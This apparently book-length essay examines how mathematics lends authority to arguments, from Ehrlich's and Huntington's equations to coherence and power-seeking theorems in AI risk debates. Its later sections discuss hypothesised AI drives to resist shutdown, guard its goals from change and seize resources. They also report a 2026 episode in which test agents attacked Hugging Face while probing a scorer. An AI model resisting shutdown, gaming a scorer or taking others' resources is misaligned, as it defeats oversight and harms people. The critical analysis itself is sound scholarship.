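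Analysts sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear losing readers' trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Stating the uncertainty reduced trust in the numbers and their source only slightly, and mostly when it was stated in words instead of as a numerical range. This is encouraging for anyone writing for the general public, but the Army engineers in Porter's history had more to fear from admitting uncertainty, because their readers included railway companies looking for a reason to stop the canal.

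### Ehrlich's formula on television

The mathematician Neal Koblitz collected examples from outside the laboratory. In *Mathematics as Propaganda* (1981), he recalls his surprise at seeing an equation on the *Tonight Show*, an American late-night talk show. The guest, Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*, was arguing that the way to protect the environment was to control population. According to the essay's Czech version, *Matematika jako propaganda* (1984), Ehrlich wrote D = N × I in large letters on a piece of cardboard, where D stood for the total damage to the environment, N for the number of people, and I for each person's impact. He said the equation showed that more people meant more pollution. The host, Johnny Carson, scratched his head and said that he had never understood much mathematics, but that it all looked quite impressive.

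If I is the average damage per person, the equation is true by definition, because any total is the number of people multiplied by the average. It would still be true if the population doubled while cleaner factories cut the average by two-thirds, so that total damage fell by a third. Ehrlich's conclusion also requires that I does not fall much as N grows. He and the physicist John Holdren argued in a 1971 article that impact per person can even rise with population, for example because farmers have to use poorer land. That argument is too long to fit on a piece of cardboard, but a viewer could have weighed it without algebra.

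In the equation D = N × I, D is total damage, N is the number of people, and I is the damage per person. Koblitz asked whether I was the same for him as for the president of Hooker Chemical, a company notorious for burying toxic waste. If one of ten people causes 91 units of damage and the others cause 1 each, the total is 100 and the average is 10, so the equation is correct. But if one of the other nine had never been born, the damage would have been only 1 unit lower.

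Koblitz found a similar problem with averages in *Time on the Cross* (1974), a statistical history of American slavery by Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman. They reported that slaves on one plantation received an average of 0.7 whippings a year. The historian Thomas Haskell thought this figure was too low. He also thought it was the wrong one to use, because slaveholders used whipping to frighten everyone who saw it, and slaves on that plantation saw somebody whipped about every four and a half days. General reviewers had praised the book enthusiastically, but specialists then found so many errors in it, including statistical ones, that Koblitz considered the project worthless. Some of those specialists used quantitative methods themselves, so they were better placed than the reviewers to check the calculations.

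Koblitz thought that people need more knowledge and confidence to attack an argument when it is put in mathematical form. He saw this in his own students when he showed them three models of world population. All three started with 4 billion people and growth of 2 percent a year, but they made different assumptions about how that rate would change. Their projections for a century later were 29.6, 7.9 and 9.5 billion. His students usually had no idea what to make of this, because they expected mathematics to give one definite answer. World population passed 4 billion in the mid-1970s. For fifty years later, the models project 10.9, 7.0 and 7.5 billion, and the actual number was a little over 8 billion.

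Koblitz admitted he had used mathematics as propaganda himself. In 1969, for a leaflet supporting strikers at General Electric, he drew a graph of the company's profits rising alongside American deaths in Vietnam. He knew that whoever draws a graph can make any two rising quantities look alike by choosing the scales.

### Huntington's equations

Koblitz's main academic example was Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist who had advised the State Department on Vietnam. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), Huntington summed up the effects of modernisation in three equations:

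- social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration
- social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation
- political participation ÷ political institutionalisation = political instability

Roughly, people who move to towns and learn to read want more than a poor economy can give them. If they can't get ahead individually, they turn to politics, and weak parties and governments can't cope with them. Koblitz applied school algebra to the equations and found that social mobilisation equals the product of economic development, mobility opportunities, institutionalisation and instability. Taken literally, this means a country with no instability has no social mobilisation. When a friend of his made this kind of criticism in a seminar on historical methods, the professors and the other students objected, and some of them had trouble following the algebra.

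In March 1986, Serge Lang, a number theorist at Yale, found the political scientist Samuel Huntington on his ballot for the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy advises the US government, and its members must vote for candidates in every field for their ballots to count, so mathematicians help choose political scientists. Lang argued against Huntington in The Harvard Crimson the following year, concentrating on a passage that cited a correlation of .50 between frustration and instability in 62 countries. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Lang asked whether Huntington had a "social frustration meter", and why he gave two decimal places and no margin of error. If the countries were a random sample, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.29 to 0.67, so the second decimal place gave readers no information.

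Lang's best example was South Africa, which the study had classed as a satisfied society while the apartheid government ruled some 20 million Black people without their consent. Joshua Katz, a student at Yale, had already raised the point in a letter to *Science*, which did not publish it. Katz was taking a course that required Huntington's book, and his professor asked him not to hand out his analysis in class. Koblitz (2014) says in *Mathematics and Narratives, Take Two* that the measure of satisfaction included the number of telephones per person. White South Africans owned many telephones, so the average hid the same kind of difference as Ehrlich's I.

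Lang's article also quotes some officials who read Huntington critically. In 1967 Huntington wrote a report on Vietnam for the State Department, and a department memorandum agreed with much of it. But the officials who wrote the memorandum noticed, without needing any mathematics, that his proposals depended on eliminating the Vietcong's forces and that he had not said how or when anyone could do this.

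### The vote and the defence

Lang sent the Academy's members thick packets of photocopied letters and asked for donations towards the postage. In 1987 Huntington received enough postal votes for the annual meeting to consider him, but The Harvard Crimson reported that his opponents blocked his election after a floor fight before 530 members. It was his second rejection in a row. Time described the debate as acrimonious.

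A social scientist in the Academy said anonymously that Huntington's critics wanted certainty and could not tolerate ambiguity. This does not answer Lang's complaint about the correlation, because a figure with two decimal places and no margin of error hides ambiguity.

The biologist Jared Diamond made a better defence in the magazine *Discover*, and Hubey (1995) reposted an abridged copy in *What is Science?*. Diamond agreed that Lang had identified a key problem, but he said scientists in every field have to decide what to measure when they study something they cannot observe directly. Chemists, for example, infer how much of a substance is present from the light it absorbs. Diamond thought Lang's joke about the meter showed ignorance of how social scientists do the same thing. He also noticed that people who would never mock a paper on number theory feel qualified to dismiss one on politics.

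He was right that researchers can measure frustration indirectly. But chemists can check their light readings against samples of known strength, and checking the frustration measure against South Africa should have made anyone doubt it. Even a good measure wouldn't show that the three equations were true. Researchers would still have to find that frustration equals mobilisation divided by development.

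Koblitz (1988) continued the attack in *A tale of three equations; or the emperors have no clothes*, and the economist and Nobel laureate Herbert Simon replied in the same journal. In *Unclad emperors*, Simon (1988) argues that much ordinary reasoning about quantities uses only their order, meaning which is larger. On this reading, Huntington's first equation would mean only that frustration rises with mobilisation and falls with development.

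That is a sensible claim, but it is weaker than the equation. Suppose country A scores 4 for mobilisation and 2 for development, while country B scores 9 and 6. Dividing gives A a frustration of 2 and B only 1.5. If the scores only rank countries, another researcher can square the mobilisation scores without changing the ranking. A then gets 16/2 = 8 and B gets 81/6 = 13.5, so B is now more frustrated. When one country scores higher on both measures, the rankings alone can't determine which is more frustrated, but dividing the scores makes it look as if they can.

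Most of the Academy's physicists and chemists were probably no better prepared to judge research on political instability than Carson was to judge an equation. Some may have checked Lang's quotations, but others may have voted with him because he was an eminent mathematician. Huntington's opponents could therefore have benefited from the authority of mathematics too.

### How general the effect is

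The experiments give some support to the narrow claim that irrelevant mathematics can lead graduates with little mathematical training to rate research slightly higher when they judge it quickly. They don't show that such readers believe the conclusion, and nobody in Eriksson's experiment had to act on what they read. Koblitz and Lang chose their cases for being outrageous, and neither could know how people would have reacted to the same claims in prose. Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* sold millions of copies, mostly to people who had never seen the equation he showed on a piece of cardboard.

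Even a small gain could matter when proposals compete. Suppose reviewers score grant proposals on a 100-point scale, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and the top tenth are funded. If one applicant's score goes up by 4.7 points, the average gain Eriksson found, the chance of a grant rises from 10 percent to about 17 percent. But reviewers who know the field might mark a proposal down for an irrelevant equation, as the neuroscientists sometimes did with explanations that contained irrelevant neuroscience.

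A more useful experiment would give some agency staff a real policy argument in prose and others the same argument with a theorem. Both versions would contain the same plainly false bridge assumption. Comparing how many people in each group noticed it would show whether the mathematics makes such mistakes harder to notice or, as its defenders claim, easier.

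## Coherence theorems and the claim that advanced AI will maximise utility

Since about 2007, some people who worry about AI have argued that a sufficiently capable AI will act as if it were maximising expected utility. They cite mathematical results, which writers on AI call coherence theorems, as proof that any other agent risks a sure loss. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a program. In 2023 a philosopher reviewed the cited theorems and reported that none of them establishes the claim, though many of the people who had repeated it were able to check it themselves.

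### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a certain outcome is a lottery with one outcome. X ≻ Y means the agent prefers X to Y, and X ≽ Y means it likes X at least as much as Y. The lottery *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. The theorem has four axioms, in which *p* and *q* lie strictly between 0 and 1.

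| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equally good |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Its rankings do not go round in circles |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then for some *p* and *q*, *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ Y ≻ *q*X + (1 − *q*)Z | It will risk the worst for the best if the risk is small enough, but not if the risk is too large |
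| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z | Mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change which it prefers |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if somebody could give each outcome a number *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected *u*.

Suppose a traveller prefers a beach holiday to a city break, and a city break to staying at home. Let the beach be worth 1 and home 0. If she satisfies the axioms, she will like some gamble between the beach and home exactly as much as the city break. If that gamble gives her the beach with probability 0.7, the city break is worth 0.7. We can now predict choices she has not yet faced. She will prefer the city break to a coin toss between the beach and home, which is worth 0.5. She will also prefer a coin toss between the beach and the city, worth 0.85,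 to an 80 percent chance of the beach and otherwise home, worth 0.8.

The numbers describe her preferences compactly, and she need not know them. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers are enough to describe her preferences over all of them. Nothing in the theorem concerns losses, rivals or machines, so anyone who applies it to a future AI must also assume that the AI's preferences will satisfy the axioms.

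### The money pump

The usual argument for that assumption is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the one it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay a trader a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has A again and is three cents poorer. No utility function *u* fits these preferences, since it would need *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A).

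*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a similar money pump for independence. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires *u*($1 million) to be greater than 0.9 × *u*($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller.

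A trader can exploit this by offering you a coin toss. On heads you get nothing, and on tails you get whichever prize a switch selects, either the certain million or the 90 percent chance of five million. Before the toss you face the second pair of gambles, so you pay a cent to set the switch to the chance of five million. If the coin lands tails, you face the first pair, so you pay another cent to set the switch back to the certain million.

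Both pumps work only on agents who don't look ahead. If the agent in the first example knows which offers are coming and that the trader will leave after a refusal, it can reason backwards. Once it held B it would pay for A, so accepting B means ending up with A. It prefers C to A, so it stops at C, having paid one cent for something it likes better. In the second example, someone who expects to move the switch back would never pay to move it. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps that work on agents with foresight, but these too depend on assumptions about how the agent plans.

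Money pumps can still be useful criticism. In the Arbital essay, a hospital administrator can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $10,000 on hygiene training that should save 100 people. If he pays for the transplant and skips the training, he could have saved more lives for less money. More generally, when no single price per life fits all his choices, he can usually save more people by moving money around. He can see this without believing that lives have a price.

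### From the pump to a dangerous machine

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument about AI in a 2007 paper and again in the better-known *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He begins the 2008 paper by arguing that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He appeals to von Neumann's mathematics to explain why.

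The steps are easiest to follow in the transcript of a short talk he gave that year, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He tells his audience that, according to the expected utility theorem, "any agent must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility", and that others can exploit an agent that does not. His example is somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes time and energy travelling in circles.

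Omohundro then argues that markets and natural selection punish only the kinds of irrational behaviour that competitors are currently exploiting. An AI that could rewrite its own program would look for every possible weakness and fix those that didn't take too many resources to fix. In the limit, it would become a rational economic agent with a definite utility function. If its utility came from playing chess, it would protect that utility function from change, since with different goals it might play less chess. It would avoid being switched off for the same reason, and it would want more energy and matter because these help with almost any goal.

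The last step is the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Omohundro's later paper *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) also derives it from expected utility. Omohundro argues that since most goals need resources, a rational system that aims to maximise expected utility will try to get them. He calls such tendencies drives, and says a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

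Even if the theorem were exactly as Omohundro states it, it would support only the opening of this argument. The claims about self-improvement and about what a chess robot would do when it isn't playing chess are predictions.

Yudkowsky's version relies on many theorems, which he compares to "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". He adds that no rival to expected utility has similar support. But he also says that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and that he doesn't know how to reduce the theorem he considers the real argument to a simple demonstration. He offers expected utility as an interim answer to how an advanced AI would look to humans who could not see it making mistakes.

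Readers could easily miss these qualifications. The forum post *Why you must maximize expected utility* has an unqualified title, but its opening paragraph restricts the claim to people who are trying to steer the future in a consistent direction. It also uses a money pump to help explain why anyone should want to follow the axioms.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that even if an AI maximises expected utility, we know nothing about what it will do, because any behaviour fits some utility function.

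An agent's history is a complete record of what it observes and does. A utility function can assign 1 to a history if every action in it is the one the agent would in fact take at that point, and 0 otherwise. The agent always gets 1, the highest possible score, so it maximises expected utility. This is true of a robot that only twitches, a program that shuts down whenever anyone asks, and even the victim of the money pump. If that victim values having C after the first trade, B after the second and A after the third, it has spent its three cents on what it wanted. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

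Shah also asks us to imagine an AI that can predict everything with certainty. It would never face a lottery, so the theorem would imply little about it beyond transitivity, meaning that if it chooses X over Y and Y over Z, it chooses X over Z. Such an AI would be at least as dangerous as one that had to deal with uncertainty. But nobody could infer from transitivity that an AI would end humanity, so the argument that it is dangerous must depend on some other premise.

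*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, grants that his argument is technically sound but says it misses a connection. The most obvious way to repair the coherence argument is to restrict what utility can depend on. If an agent cares only about what it has at the end, it wastes money when it pays three cents to go round in a circle, so the axioms do rule something out. That restriction is too tight for people, who also care about how they got where they are, but letting utility depend on the whole history is too loose to rule anything out. Other participants proposed to count a system as goal-directed only when a simple utility function predicts its behaviour well. "It wants to win" is short and predicts a chess program's next move well, whereas a utility function for the twitching robot would be as long as a list of its twitches.

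With any such restriction, the first part of the argument is that an AI will care mainly about future outcomes, and the second is that an agent that cares about future outcomes will tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. The theorem gives no support to the first part, because whether an AI cares about outcomes depends on how people build and train it.

Chess programs have been far better than any human for years, and none has resisted being turned off. This shows that excellent play towards a goal is not enough to produce the behaviour Omohundro describes. It does not refute him, because his robot was meant to be able to reason about the world and change its own program, while a chess engine only chooses among legal moves. In the same debate, somebody described a program that evolved to play tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. It won by making the board so large that its opponents ran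 out of memory and crashed. Nobody had given it a plan to attack other programs, but the rules of the game allowed it to do so, and the search found a way.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that Shah had gone too far. She argues that coherence arguments still give advanced AI a push towards goal-directedness, which she defines as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This claim is much weaker than Omohundro's "must", and more believable. But the push doesn't determine which outcomes an agent will favour, because an incoherent agent can become coherent in many ways. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can escape the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and its favourite will then be A, B or C, depending on which one it reverses.

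### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, attacked the mathematics itself in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He takes the argument to rest on the premise that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley then checks what each cited theorem shows.

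| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Agents who satisfy certain axioms act as if they maximise expected utility | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any limit on its preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any mention of losses or preferences |
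| Complete class theorem | An agent avoids dominated policies exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

Dutch book arguments do show that inconsistent probabilities can lead to a certain loss. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone gives a coin a 0.6 chance of heads and a 0.7 chance of tails. They value a promise of 0.8 apples on either result at 1.3 × 0.8, or 1.04 apples, so they will trade a whole apple for it and lose 0.2 apples however the coin lands. But the example shows only that their probabilities should add up to 1.

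Thornley thinks the mistaken premise began with Omohundro's 2007 paper. Omohundro claimed to derive the expected utility theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Thornley says that Omohundro ignored completeness and continuity, and that for choices under uncertainty he relied on a simpler variant of an argument from a 1987 paper by Green. Green had assumed every axiom except independence and claimed to offer only "a qualified bolstering" of independence.

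The completeness axiom forbids what Thornley calls a preferential gap, though it seems the most harmless axiom because an agent facing two options has to do something. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that, unlike indifference, can survive a small improvement to one option. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, an extra dollar in either pot settles the choice. But if you can't decide between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't help.

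The money pump against preference gaps has two steps. First you may take the egg or pass. If you pass, you may have either the album for free or the egg for one dollar. You don't prefer the egg to the album, so you might pass. You don't prefer the album to the egg at that price, so you might then pay a dollar for the egg you could have had for nothing.

Thornley's solution is never to choose an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. After turning down the free egg, you can't take the egg with the fee, so you take the album. The rule hasn't made you act against a preference, because you don't prefer the egg with the fee to the album.

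He also proves that it never will if the agent foresees the choices it will face and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the rule forbids B because B is worse than an earlier option A, and leaves only C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Every option at the second step is therefore worse than one available at the first, so an agent who looked ahead would not have proceeded to the second step.

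Thornley's rule has a weakness that he doesn't discuss, although he finds it in John Wentworth's suggested rule of trading only for things you strictly prefer. Suppose you hold the egg and can swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. Wentworth's agent refuses the first swap and misses the dollar. Thornley's rule, as stated, allows the same mistake. To be sure of avoiding it, an agent also has to compare whole plans and stick to the one it chooses.

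An agent who follows such a rule need not be maximising any utility function. If it were, taking the album over the egg on Monday would mean that the album is worth at least as much to it as the egg. Taking the egg over the album and a dollar on Tuesday would mean that the egg is worth at least as much as the album and a dollar. If the agent likes dollars, no fixed values fit both choices. Ordinary people choose like this without losing their money through a series of such trades.

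### Gustafsson and the forum replies

In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms. According to Thornley, his improved pump for completeness depends on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. On this principle, the free egg is irrelevant once you have passed it up, so paying for the egg cannot be irrational. But passing up the free egg and then paying for it is clearly irrational. Gustafsson holds that any irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, so the mistake must have been to pass. From this he derives a general rule against passing in such cases, which he uses to build a pump that the agent has no permissible way to avoid.

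Thornley answers that Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, while the argument about AI is a prediction of how AI will behave. A program with a memory can take account of an option it turned down earlier, whether or not philosophers consider that rational. Gustafsson's other money pumps don't help either, since he says in a footnote that his arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence all assume completeness.

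Thornley's title annoyed many of his readers. One replied that the results are plainly theorems about coherence, and that by Thornley's reasoning Arrow's impossibility theorem would not be about voting, since people can dispute its assumptions too. Thornley agreed that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result counts as a coherence theorem on a looser definition, but said that his opponents' premise is still false.

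The same critic also said that almost nobody believed every advanced AI would obey the axioms exactly, since a very powerful AI might break them over some trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley replied that he was disputing a weaker claim, that every agent who breaks the axioms will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. Nobody in the exchange produced a theorem that establishes even this. The critic's best challenge asked for a description of a powerful and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and isn't stupid. Thornley has since proposed deliberately building AI with such preferences so that it has no reason to resist shutdown, but nobody yet knows whether a highly capable system of this kind would work well.

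Yudkowsky responded differently to doubters of the older argument. In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which Thornley quotes, he said that to share his concept of utility a person would have to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe", and suggested pumping money from imaginary agents a few dozen times. He may well have learned something from such practice, but anyone who hasn't done it has to take his word for what they would learn. An argument that was supposed to rest on proofs therefore depends on deference to him.

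### Whether an AI would avoid exploitation

Even if violating an axiom did expose an agent to a money pump, its designers might have higher priorities than preventing it, as the philosopher Adam Bales argues against the assumption that advanced AI won't be exploitable. Companies face ruthless competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards still vote, presumably because nobody is exploiting them or because voting has advantages that make up for any losses.

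Bales argues that immunity to money pumps is less valuable than it sounds. Only an adversary who knows the agent's preferences and can offer the right trades can use a money pump. An adversary can also exploit the agent through lies, threats or a better understanding of the stock market, and satisfying the axioms does not protect against these.

Immunity to exploitation also requires a great deal of computation. A program that distinguishes only 40 yes-or-no features of the world has over a trillion possible states to consider, and weighing them all for every decision is infeasible. Bales raises another difficulty, about AI that builds its own successors. Suppose an AI has circular preferences, including one for C over A, and designs a coherent successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would regard as paying to make things worse. The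 original AI therefore has a reason not to remove the circularity.

He also finds that nobody has constructed a true money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a cent to avoid a 10 percent chance of some disaster, and the same to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. That may be foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, and an AI that regarded some kind of suffering as infinitely bad might do it deliberately.

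These objections don't refute a more modest version of the argument. Developers and competitors will probably remove the mistakes that seriously hurt an AI's performance in situations it often meets, so its choices in those situations may come to look roughly like expected utility maximisation. Bales accepts something like this. But predicting anything dangerous also requires an account of what the AI's utility function is like, which the axioms don't provide.

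### The case without the theorem

Some defenders think that the argument was always conditional and that critics have misread it. They take it to mean only that if an agent skilfully pursues outcomes, expected utility is the right way to model it. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a critique of Yudkowsky's record, originally treated coherence arguments as evidence against his judgement. After comments from Shah and others, its author said that there was a more positive interpretation and that the example should be given more caveats or removed. The conditional claim is reasonable, but it presupposes the goal-directedness that Omohundro's audience might have thought he had proved.

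More recently, a defender in the same debate has argued from how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, and training strengthens whatever scores well. If the score depends on later results, going round in circles scores poorly, so training weakens the habits that lead to it. Training would also eliminate Shah's invented utility functions, which assign high value to one exact sequence of actions. Shah now thinks it more likely than he once did that such training will produce goal-directed systems, and objects only to the claim that the theorem shows this.

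The defender's example was a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported the following month that about 700 agents took part and seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. The attack is good evidence that trained systems can pursue an outcome in ways their developers did not intend. We can learn almost nothing from it about whether their preferences are complete or satisfy independence, and the agents did not need either property to break in.

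Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the best-known recent statement of the case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), for general readers. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training without understanding the result, that training them to succeed at hard tasks makes them behave as if they want things, and that those wants will differ from what the developers intended. They compare this to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and produced people who like artificial sweeteners. The book's main argument doesn't depend on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

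Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who say that critics accuse their own work of endangering the world, complain that the book offers "vague theoretical arguments" and lengthy parables and analogies where they expected evidence. The complaint is partly fair, because the comparison with natural selection also needs a bridge assumption, namely that training shapes a program's goals in roughly the way evolution shaped human appetites. But researchers can investigate that assumption by training systems and observing their behaviour, and a reader can doubt it without first looking up a theorem.

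## Power-seeking theorems and what they show about real AI systems

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea behind Omohundro's chess robot, arguing that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue survival and resources as means to their goals. Sceptics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, replied that people were attributing the drives of animals to machines. No existing machine could settle the question, so some researchers tried to prove Bostrom's thesis.

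### A universe of bits

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published one of the earliest formal versions of the power-seeking argument in 2015. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) describes its main example, a toy universe of regions made of bits. An AI can burn a 1 in any region to get a unit of energy, and can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It gives each region a weight and tries to maximize the weighted number of 1s.

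Suppose the universe has two regions, each with ten 1s and ten 0s, and people live in one of them. The AI gives the people's region a weight of 1 and the other region a weight of 3, so the universe starts out worth 10 + 30 = 40 to it. If the AI burns every 1 in the people's region and uses the energy to fill the other, the universe is worth 60. If the people's region has a weight of 5 instead, the universe starts at 80, and the AI can get it to 100 by stripping the other region for the people's benefit.

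Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version of this. If an AI can easily draw resources from a region, and would gain more elsewhere than it could lose there, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks an indifferent AI would leave people alone, because they would need to show that our resources are not worth the effort of taking them.

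Thorstad finds it plausible but unsurprising that an AI would use up things it cares little about, as he does when he grinds coffee beans every morning. In the model, the AI robs people or helps them depending on how much weight it gives them, and that weight is an input chosen by the modeller. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that human preferences are complicated and that a machine's would be independent of ours, but neither claim follows from the theorems. Thorstad also lists ways designers might limit the AI's willingness to sacrifice people for its other goals, such as capping its utility or making it risk-averse. Nobody knows how well these would work in a very capable system.

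### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to reach a conclusion without assuming any particular goal. They revised the paper over two years, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, published it in 2021. Rohin Shah, the critic of coherence arguments, was a co-author.

The theorems apply to finite Markov decision processes. Such a process has finite lists of states and actions, and a rule that gives the chance of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. When γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now is worth 7.29.

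A simple example is a robot that can either shut down permanently or walk along a corridor and then settle permanently in room B or room C. The corridor gives no reward. Shutdown, B and C give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step, in an order we don't know. The robot cares only about its long-run average reward.

| Shutdown | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on, go to C |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on, go to B |
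| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on, go to C |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on, go to B |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |

Shutdown is best in 2 of the 6 orders. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and B pairs each order in which shutdown is best with one in which B is best. The same holds for C, so each of the three outcomes is best in a third of the orders.

Turner and colleagues' proofs use swaps like these. When they write that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements support the claim as oppose it. An even split therefore counts as "most", although in cases like the robot's they can also prove that the reverse claim fails. They count every rearrangement equally, but warn in a footnote that some may be more likely in practice.

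If there were 1,000 rooms instead of two, shutdown would be best in only 1 order in 1,001. Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to Pac-Man, the video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. A player about to walk into a ghost can reach one lasting outcome by continuing, the "game over" screen, and thousands of others by turning away. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, including ones unrelated to its score, a patient player does best by turning away.

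### Power as a technical term

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s* and discount rate γ, POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]. V\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and E averages over the possible reward functions. They subtract R(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction (1 − γ)/γ keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

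A robot in the corridor can always pick the better of B and C, so the corridor's power is the robot's average reward over the six orders, which is 8/3, or about 2.67. The power of shutdown is 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. But if every reward function in the average favoured shutdown, shutdown would have the most power of any state.

Moving to a state with more power is not always the best plan. Turner at first implied a stronger link between the two, then corrected this in a post called *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* after Shah and another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, noticed the problem. In his example, college leads to two careers and trade school leads to a third, but trade-school graduates can go to college afterwards, so trade school keeps all three careers open. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4 and the best of two averages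 2/3, so trade school gives more power. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, two students in three should go straight to college.

The robot's choice also depends on how much it discounts later rewards. Suppose the robot at the fork has γ = 0.5, so that each step of delay halves a reward. The corridor delays B and C by one step, so a reward of 3 in either room is worth only 1.5 at the fork. The robot now does best by shutting down whenever shutdown gives a reward of 2 or 3, which is 4 of the 6 orders. Some of Turner and colleagues' theorems hold for every γ, but these require the options on one side to contain an exact copy of those on the other, which the corridor prevents. Their result about avoiding shutdown covers agents that maximise average reward, which is the limit as γ approaches 1.

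### From the theorems to the conjecture

The paper's title and its discussion of misbehaving machines cover much more ground than its proofs. Turner and colleagues are open about this.

| Claim | Status in the paper |
|---|---|
| States with more options have more power, for most reward functions | Proved, if one set of options contains a copy of the other |
| Patient optimal agents avoid a permanent shutdown state, for most reward functions | Proved, if they can reach several other lasting states |
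| Optimal agents gather resources at the expense of others | Conjecture |
| The main conclusions extend to trained systems, which are rarely optimal | Expectation |
| Agents that seek power tend to disempower other agents | Open question |

In the discussion at the end, Turner and colleagues ask readers to imagine a real-world intelligent agent that begins to misbehave. Its designers might hope to deactivate it, but an agent that maximises average reward would generally stop them if it could. "Extrapolating from our results", they conjecture that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else. In the conclusion they warn that they have not mathematically proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

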